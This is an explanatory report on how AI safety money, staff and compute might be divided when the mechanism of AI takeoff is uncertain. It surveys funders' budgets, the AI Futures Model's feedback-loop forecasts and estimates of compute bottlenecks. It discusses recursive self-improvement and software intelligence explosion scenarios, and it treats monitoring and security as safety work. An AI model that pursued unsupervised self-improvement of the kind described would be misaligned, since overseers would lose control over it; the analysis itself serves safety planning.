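# Dividing AI safety resources when the mechanism of AI takeoff is uncertain

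## The problem of dividing a safety budget across possible takeoffs

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because they act on aims their makers did not intend. It requires money, skilled staff and computing power ("compute"). Research on training models to behave as intended competes for these resources with work on an international agreement about AI chips and on rules for the hospitals and banks that use AI. Which of these does the most good depends on how AI will advance, which nobody knows yet.

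The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI risk, published the abstract of an early project to model the value of extra resources in AI safety. The project assumed that the best work depends on when human-level AI arrives, what design produces it, and whether better systems quickly supersede the first one. Direct work on safety is preferable if human-level AI is close, while theory and building the field matter more if it is distant. The researchers planned to estimate how likely each scenario was and use the results to advise funders and policymakers.

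Much current AI safety planning relies on forecasts in which AI systems speed up their own improvement by doing AI research. The AI Futures Model, a leading quantitative forecast, centres on this feedback loop. If the loop is weaker than forecasters assume, or if something else determines how fast AI improves, a good deal of money and many people may be assigned to the wrong work.

### When takeoff starts, how fast it goes and what drives it

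*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts in AI research to far exceeding people in nearly every field. Possible takeoffs can differ in when they start, how long they last, and their *mechanism*, the causal process that sets their pace.

Three possible mechanisms matter here. In a *software feedback loop*, AI systems improve AI software, which makes them better at improving it, without needing more chips. Taken far enough, this leads to what Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this point has not been reached and is not inevitable. In *physical scale-up*, progress waits on better chips, more chips, power and factories, which AI may speed up but cannot skip. In *gradual diffusion*, which is not strictly a takeoff, capabilities rise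 and their effects arrive as fast as people and institutions adopt them.

People often conflate the date, speed and mechanism of takeoff, with some reason. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, Forethought expects a fast takeoff driven largely by software. In the later worlds, it expects a slower takeoff that is more likely to be driven mainly by chip production. This is because improvements can feed back through software, chip design or chip production, and AI will probably automate the faster of these loops first. Also, if each gain in intelligence is harder or more expensive to get, takeoff comes later and goes more slowly. An early date is therefore some evidence, though not conclusive evidence, for a fast takeoff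 driven by software.

The expected mechanism of takeoff affects how safety money should be spent, even when the expected date is the same. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to match human AI researchers in 2030. The first expects a software feedback loop, in which a company could go from matching its own researchers to far surpassing them in perhaps a few months, on chips it already owns, and outsiders might notice very little. Safety money would then have to fund things that are ready inside the company before 2030, such as training methods, monitoring, and security against theft of the model. The second expects physical scale-up, in which each step needs new data centres and power plants. These take years to build and are hard to hide, which gives inspectors something to count and diplomats time to negotiate, so funding an agreement on chips looks much more worthwhile.

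Even if both forecasters expect takeoff to last two years, they could still have reason to divide the budget differently if they expect different mechanisms. An agreement that froze the world's stock of AI chips would halt physical scale-up but do much less to slow a software feedback loop, which can run on existing chips.

A milder version of this disagreement has already come up over real data. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI itself accounts for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research and development. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below 50%. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and that this extra compute accounts for part of the acceleration. In the model used, software progress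 is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, so doubling labour alone multiplies the rate of progress by about 1.46, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Tadepalli concludes that the larger role for compute favours rules that restrict research compute. The two causes are not independent, since on Tadepalli's account AI's help is the reason for adding the compute. Even so, the policies that an estimated speed-up supports depend on what one thinks caused it.

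### Who does the dividing

Foundations and donors control grants. They can start organisations and fund research that has no customer, but they cannot sign a treaty or order a company to train its models differently. The largest of them in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

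The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the public grantmaking platform Manifund, is the best overview of the field as a whole. The table gives the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026, with the six smallest funders combined.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own statements |
| OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate; the foundation has published no list of these grants |
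| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60M | $200M | A target on a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M | Upper limit for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation (pooled fund) | no figure | $100M | A plan, with over $60M raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (mainly Jaan Tallinn's money) | $35M | $64M | The fund's own total |
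| Lightcone Commons (new joint funding round) | $0 | $45M | Expected size of its first round |
| Six smaller funders | about $32M | about $93M | Mixed, partly estimates |

The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, so giving has roughly tripled in a year. Both totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another, and several of the 2026 entries are hoped-for amounts. Estimates of Coefficient Giving's 2025 giving also differ. Manifund gets $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient Giving's public funds, while Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million covers a narrower set of work.

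Much more money could become available. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), chief executive Alexander Berger discusses an estimate that public listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would mean nearly $40 billion across all causes. But grantmakers' time is already a tighter constraint than money. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimates that one new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Recruiters have an incentive to stress the need, but Coefficient Giving's general update also gives staff time as the main limit. A foundation that divides a budget is therefore also dividing the attention of a fairly small number of people.

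Coefficient Giving hedges to some extent. One team works on what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years, while its other AI teams are organised by theme and hedge across different dates. Hedging across dates does not necessarily hedge across mechanisms, as the two forecasters of 2030 show. The public totals don't show how much of the money depends on the software feedback loop, because Manifund sorts it by funder.

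AI companies control compute, their own researchers, access to unreleased models, and whether to train or release a system. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes the basic choice as dividing compute among research that makes models more capable, research that makes them safer, and customers. Extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. Anthropic has begun to publish part of this split as one of the three measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

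In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If research used all of that compute, safety's 6% would be about $600 million a quarter, but the real figure is smaller because customers use a large part. If we assume for illustration that research uses half and that the July week was typical, safety work would use about $300 million of compute a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year. Even without salaries, that is the same order of magnitude as the total Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

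OpenAI has published a figure of about 20% for the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring (Constantin, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, August 2026). This overhead is added to the compute used for other work, whereas Anthropic's 6% is a share of a research budget, so the two percentages do not show which company does more for safety.

Governments control law, treaties and public money. The clearest recent figures come from Britain, where HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, about $161 million at the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute tests the most powerful models before their release. The same package includes £165 million for defence against biological threats and £130 million for AI in cyber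 defence. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) gives a headline figure of more than £700 million, but that includes support for British technology firms as well as AI safety. In the United States, Manifund lists AI Forge, a joint programme of two federal research agencies that funds university work on interpreting and controlling AI, with awards of about $1.5 million each. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have had a hard time keeping staff, and sees room for philanthropy to build expertise that regulators can hire later.

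The three groups overlap. The British institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million, has Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies among its backers, and the chipmaker NVIDIA has promised compute worth $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain. But an allocator's options still depend heavily on its group. A company can move compute to safety research within a week but has little say over a treaty, while a government is in nearly the opposite position. A large foundation can put at least some money into almost any kind of safety work, so it is the closest real counterpart to the allocator in the example that follows.

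### A running example

This example uses invented numbers so that we can apply different budgeting rules to the same case. An allocator has 100 units to spend on AI safety and can buy three kinds of work.

| Mechanism | Probability | Work that pays under it | Leverage weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software feedback loop | 0.5 | Laboratory work: alignment methods, monitoring, security | 3 |
| Physical scale-up | 0.3 | Compute and treaty work | 2 |
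| Gradual diffusion | 0.2 | Adoption safeguards: sector rules, liability, incident reporting | 1 |

The budget is 100 units so that every amount is also a percentage. A unit can stand for money, staff time or compute. For a foundation that gives $1 billion a year, one unit would be $10 million.

The allocator assigns a probability of 0.5 to the software feedback loop, 0.3 to physical scale-up and 0.2 to gradual diffusion. These add up to 1 because the example assumes that exactly one of the three mechanisms occurs. In reality, mechanisms can mix, or one can take over from another partway through.

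Each kind of work helps under only one mechanism. Laboratory work covers alignment methods (ways of getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend), monitoring of what AI systems do, and security against theft and sabotage. Compute and treaty work is tracking chips and data centres and preparing agreements between states to limit them. Adoption safeguards are rules for particular sectors, laws on who pays when an AI system does damage, and arrangements for reporting incidents. The strict pairing is the least realistic part of the example, since good monitoring would surely be worth something during physical scale-up too. But it makes the effect of a wrong guess easy to see, because units spent on the wrong mechanism do no good.

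*Leverage* is how much good a given amount of extra safety work does if a particular mechanism turns out to be the real one. The weights mean that, compared with gradual diffusion, a small amount of suitable work does three times as much good under the software feedback loop and twice as much under physical scale-up. Only the ratios matter, so weights of 30, 20 and 10 would give the same result. The reasoning behind the order is that a fast takeoff inside a few companies leaves others little time to help, so work done beforehand counts for more. Building factories and power plants gives governments some warning. Under gradual diffusion, courts, regulators and insurers can correct many mistakes as they appear, so extra work adds less to what they would do anyway. This order is disputed, and Forethought gives several considerations against it.

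The weights apply to the first units spent on each kind of work. Further units of the same kind have *diminishing returns*, meaning that each does less good than the one before. Funders normally pick the best projects first, and a tenth team testing a model for flaws will mostly find flaws that the other nine have already found. New organisations also need time to hire, however much money they receive. If g(x) is the good that x units do, g(x) rises with x, but the increase from g(x) to g(x + 1) shrinks as x grows. How quickly it shrinks is a separate assumption, which the table does not specify.

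## The feedback loop at the centre of a leading forecast

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how quickly AI takes over AI research and how much that speeds up the research. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that includes Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It first became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows about a year later. The group released the more careful model in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026.

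Both supporters and critics treat the model as a reference point. METR built a simpler forecast from it. In September 2026, the AI Futures Project published Kokotajlo's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The testimony uses the model to estimate the effects of limits on compute. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the group's forecasts influential but argues that they are far off. Tadepalli (2026), who is also a critic, writes in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that the AI safety community shares one of the model's key assumptions. These examples show that the model gets attention, but it is harder to tell how much funding is allocated because of its forecast.

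### From coding to superintelligence

The same equations run through the whole simulation, but the forecasters divide it into three stages.

In the first stage, AI automates coding. The stage ends with the *Automated Coder*, an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To predict when this will happen, the December version used METR's *time horizon*, the length of coding task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters extrapolated the time horizon as *effective compute* grows, then guessed what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Effective compute combines the computing power used for training with improvements in software, so making software ten times as efficient counts the same as using ten times as many chips.

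The second stage automates *research taste*, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Once AI writes all the code, a company can set up experiments very quickly but still has a limited number of chips to run them on, so further progress depends more and more on picking the right ones. The stage ends with the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary.

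In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help. The forecasters define *superintelligence* as AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration dies down, and superintelligence is delayed until more chips are available. The forecasters describe their conversion from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough.

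### The ratio that decides between fast and slow

In the third stage, better research taste gets more out of each experiment, but ideas become harder to find, so each further gain takes more research. The forecasters combine these two effects into a ratio, b, which is the time one doubling of *uplift* takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up AI software research. Each doubling is faster than the last if b is below 1 and slower if b is above 1.

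Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings would multiply uplift by about 1,000.

| b | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about a week | 19 months |
| 0.9 | 2.3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.6 years | 13 years |

With b at 0.7, even an endless series of doublings would take only 20 months in total. The forecasters leave the limits of intelligence out of this calculation, but real progress would slow as it neared those limits.

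We can derive b from how fast taste improves and how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each time AI software doubles in efficiency, better taste multiplies the speed of research by 2^t, while the research needed for the next doubling of efficiency grows by a factor of 2^h. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(h − t) times as long as the one before. It takes 1/t doublings of efficiency to double the speed of research, so b = 2^((h − t)/t) = 2^(h/t − 1). If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, t is larger than h and b is below 1.

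In the December version's median case, h is 0.315 and t is 0.248, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Raising t by 27% would bring b down to 1, and the value of t is quite uncertain. It depends on how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than the median researcher does, and on how quickly AI taste improves. The forecasters estimated that speed from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures.

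With Lifland's parameters, b was below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. The median b in the older model behind *AI 2027* was about 0.7. So by December 2025, a group known for predicting a very fast takeoff thought it more likely than not that research taste alone would fail to produce one. The odds that it would succeed have probably risen since. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that an unpublished evaluation led Lifland to raise his estimates of both quantities behind t, which lowers b.

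This b leaves out growth in compute, which also speeds up takeoff. If a company keeps adding chips, the later doublings come sooner, so a b of 1.2 need not mean 13 years. Two simulations can show equally fast takeoffs for different reasons. One may have a b of 0.8 and need no new chips, while the other has a b of 1.1 and a rapidly growing supply of them. A limit on chip production would mainly slow the second.

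### What the forecasters correct by hand

The forecasters adjust the model's output to reach their final view. In December, the model gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder under Lifland's parameters. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, but also because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had made a similar correction to the previous model and thought events had supported it.

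Lifland adjusted the model's takeoff forecast in the opposite direction. The model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%. He made the larger change mainly because AI might also automate chip design, chip production and much of the economy, which the model leaves out. His adjustments raise the probability of a takeoff lasting one to three years from 17% to 30%. Much of his confidence in a fairly fast takeoff therefore comes from kinds of automation outside the software feedback loop.

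Brendan Halstead, who joined the published forecasts in August, made cruder corrections to the time from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To allow for automated chip production, he capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, in case the model omits research steps that must happen one after another.

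These corrections largely guard against *structural error*, where a forecast is wrong because its equations leave out or misdescribe a process. Uncertainty about a number such as t is easier to handle, because forecasters can run thousands of simulations with different values and look at the spread of results. But an equation missing from the model is missing from every simulation, so the spread doesn't reflect the omission.

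The August update corrected an error of this kind. In earlier versions, better algorithms took effect without a delay for training. In reality, a company has to train a new model before it benefits from most of them, and training takes time even when ideas come very fast. Adding the training runs made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland and colleagues suggest there may be similar omissions they haven't thought of yet.

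A larger example is the change from the *AI 2027* model to its successor. With median parameters, the older model predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The December 2025 model predicted it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes roughly one year of the difference to new parameter estimates and another to slower expected growth in compute and staff. About three years came from changes to the model itself. One of those years came from adding compute for experiments as an input to research, and the other two came from weaker effects of early automation. The old equations had allowed AI to speed up research without ideas getting harder to find, an assumption the forecasters had not realised they were making, and the code also contained a bug.

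Kokotajlo wrote in December that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates. He expected little evidence about takeoff in the following year, and thought that disagreements about how to model it mattered more than particular parameter values. If he is right, an allocator should take little reassurance from a narrow range of simulated takeoffs.

### Dating the Automated Coder

The forecast's dates are also uncertain. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), Thomas Kwa points out that a single parameter could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. If it is, the horizon eventually shoots up towards infinity. If every doubling is equally hard, growth is steady and reaching the required horizon takes much longer. Kwa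 suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle which is the case.

Kwa's alternative has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It assumes that people work only on tasks that AI cannot yet do. If AI can do half of all research tasks, the same staff can concentrate on the other half, which doubles effective human labour. At 90%, it rises tenfold. The model combines this labour with compute to produce better software, and better software automates more tasks. Kwa chose cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates research completely. Even so, the median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032.

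This is good evidence that an early date does not depend on the AI Futures Model's more elaborate parts, but it gives much less support to a very fast takeoff. Kwa left out research taste as a separate skill, which also removed the process that drives the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model. He therefore presents his model as a forecast of dates only.

The AI Futures Project's dates were also sensitive to judgement. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This was partly because the data showed time horizons doubling faster than expected. But Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

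In August the forecasters added two "anchors", or ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One is the revenue of leading AI companies, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The forecasters guessed how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring and used this relationship to estimate the capabilities required. This method does not directly account for changes in profit margins or in the share of compute that serves customers.

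The forecasters gave the most weight to the other new anchor, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolated the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder at around May 2028.

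The weak part of this calculation is its starting estimate of uplift. Anthropic staff surveyed in April reported an average uplift of 4, while METR found only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study and warned that its figures were probably too low. If uplift was 1.04 in August, the same method gives spring 2030. Self-reports can be too high. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of them to giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade for frontier AI, the median answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3.

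All three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the same person chose the main inputs to all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. Since August, their forecasts have also assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone using them to plan a budget needs a separate estimate of how likely governments or companies are to slow AI progress.

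### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions to compare with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and their August update gave roughly 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and averaging method. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

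A pace below 100% does not by itself refute the forecasters, because when they published the scenario, their median dates were somewhat later than 2027, the year they thought most likely. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, that changing the dates in the finished story would have taken a lot of work. The timelines and takeoff forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning, although the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones.

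Naam reaches a much less favourable verdict by looking at work inside AI companies. He compares the length of tasks AI completes there with the length implied by benchmarks, both at an 80% success rate. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027* the ratios are 111 and 114. If time horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap means a delay of about 20 months. Naam also finds that the gap has been growing, so the real delay may be longer.

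The two assessments measure different things, and both could be roughly right. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear goals, while research inside a company is messier. The period graded so far comes before AI has taken over AI research, so it is a fair test of how well the forecasters extrapolated trends but a very limited test of the takeoff they expect afterwards.

### The November 2026 update

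METR published its investigation of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the central estimate is that Anthropic's internal score of model capabilities has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI but presented that figure as a guess. It also believes that training compute does not explain the change, but the public version omits the evidence for this.

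Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that if METR was right, AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That would put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

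One of their methods was to keep the August model and discard every simulation that did not match the new estimate. The remaining simulations had a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, and one based on staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Filtering works well if the equations are right and the old parameter values were wrong. If the equations are wrong, it extrapolates from the few simulations that fit, perhaps for the wrong reasons.

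A result that was very unlikely under a model is also a reason to trust the model's structure less. Suppose someone was 80% sure that the structure was right, and that the observed speed-up had a 40% chance under some alternative. It had a 4% chance under the model, so their confidence in the structure should fall to about 29%. These numbers are only illustrative, and METR's estimate could itself be wrong. The forecasters considered both new parameter values and changes to the equations, but came to no strong conclusion about why the speed-up was so unlikely under the model.

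Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation goes further than METR's data. The ratio b compares successive doublings after AI has fully automated AI research, so one measurement taken before that point cannot show whether b is above or below 1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This mildly supports the view that b is low, but Anthropic redacted part of the report.

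Tadepalli objects to the structure of the AI Futures Model, which treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that matches top experts in every field as one more milestone on the same path. People who expect slower progress often dispute this step, because AI may need data from other fields that research inside an AI company cannot supply. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its findings should not change their minds on that point.

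Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

The allocator in the running example gave the software feedback loop a probability of 0.5, and that number can combine both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the allocator thinks there is an even chance that the model's structure is roughly right, and that the probability of the loop is 0.65 if it is and 0.35 if it isn't. The overall probability is then 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.5. Better parameter estimates and more simulations could improve the 0.65, but the 0.35 has to come from studying what the model leaves out.

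## How the loop could fail, and what could drive progress instead

The software feedback loop keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI makes the next one arrive sooner. Sceptics doubt this will happen, because good ideas get harder to find, testing them takes chips as well as researchers, and some of the best ones bring gains only in larger training runs. If the loop overcomes these obstacles and keeps accelerating without more hardware, forecasters call it a *software intelligence explosion*.

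### Ideas get harder to find

The AI Futures Model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A simpler measure of this effect is the *returns to research effort*, r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the research workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the larger workforce more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and slows down if r is below 1. The threshold r = 1 corresponds to b = 1 in the AI Futures Model.

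Forethought's paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models software progress after AI has automated all AI research. In its model, doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of research by 2^p. The median value of p is only 0.3, because parallel researchers duplicate some work and share a fixed amount of compute for experiments. Each doubling of software also makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^(p/r), so each doubling takes 2^(p/r − p) times as long as the previous one. At the median r of 1.2, that factor is about 0.97, which means each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. Software would have to double 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before progress became twice as fast.

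The value of 1.2 comes from a chain of adjustments.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Efficiency doublings in computer vision for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other work after the main training run adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
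| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Only the starting value is a direct measurement of r. The two upward adjustments, which nearly triple it, depend on small experiments, productivity studies and judgement. Without them, the deductions for compute and hardware would lower r to about 0.6 before the last step. To allow for this uncertainty, Forethought gives r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

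Even if r is below 1, takeoff could still be fast enough for a funder to face a year of very rapid progress. Forethought also considers the moment when a company replaces every human researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. It estimates that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. In the median case, most of the speed comes from this jump and fairly little from the loop. Forethought gives about a 60% chance that software alone produces more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it produces more than ten. These figures assume that nobody pauses to check the work.

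Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, suggests in its newsletter that many published estimates of r are too low. Those estimates are based on software becoming three times as efficient each year, while the newsletter's author guesses ten times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Going from three to ten would roughly double r, since r is a ratio of growth rates. But the author also thinks much of this growth came from larger training runs, which would lower r.

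### Experiments need computing power

If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no extra chips for experiments, most of them would be waiting for a turn. Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function that has a *constant elasticity of substitution*:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is below 1, the two are *complements*, and a shortage of either holds back progress. If σ is above 1, they are *substitutes*, and plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other.

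Suppose the weights are equal and K, L and Y all start at 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so even unlimited AI labour only doubles research speed. When σ is about 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the maximum speedup is 2^5, or 32 times.

| Elasticity σ | ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
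| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | no ceiling |

One estimate of σ for American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research were similar, software progress on existing chips could speed up by a factor of about six at most, however clever the AI. Forethought's simulation avoids such a ceiling by setting σ to 1. So does the formula that Tadepalli uses, even though Tadepalli stresses the importance of compute.

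*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 27 observations between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. It assumes that companies minimise costs. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, and the companies bought much more compute per employee, as they would if the two were good substitutes. This relationship gives a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, compute would do little to hold back the loop.

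But training runs also grew enormously, and experiments may have to grow with them to be informative about the newest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore also counted near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by the compute used to train models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not shift their spending towards staff. With this measure, they estimated a σ of −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

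The difference matters because Whitfill and Wu show that, with σ below 1, software progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, a result Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu's data are too weak to choose between the two versions. They had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The higher estimate is also fragile, because it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300.

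Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, is the fullest reply to the compute objection. Davidson points out that economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while a feedback loop would raise that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Their studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Industries also tend to reorganise around an input that has become abundant. Human firms take years to do this, but Davidson thinks AI researchers might need only days or weeks.

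Davidson also argues that experiments are the scarce input, and that better algorithms let a company run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that near-frontier experiments will not need less compute, because the frontier moves too. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute.

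This is good evidence against a σ near zero, and it casts doubt on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that the number of experiments stayed the same. It is weaker evidence against a mild bottleneck, because the growth in training runs may have produced much of the improvement.

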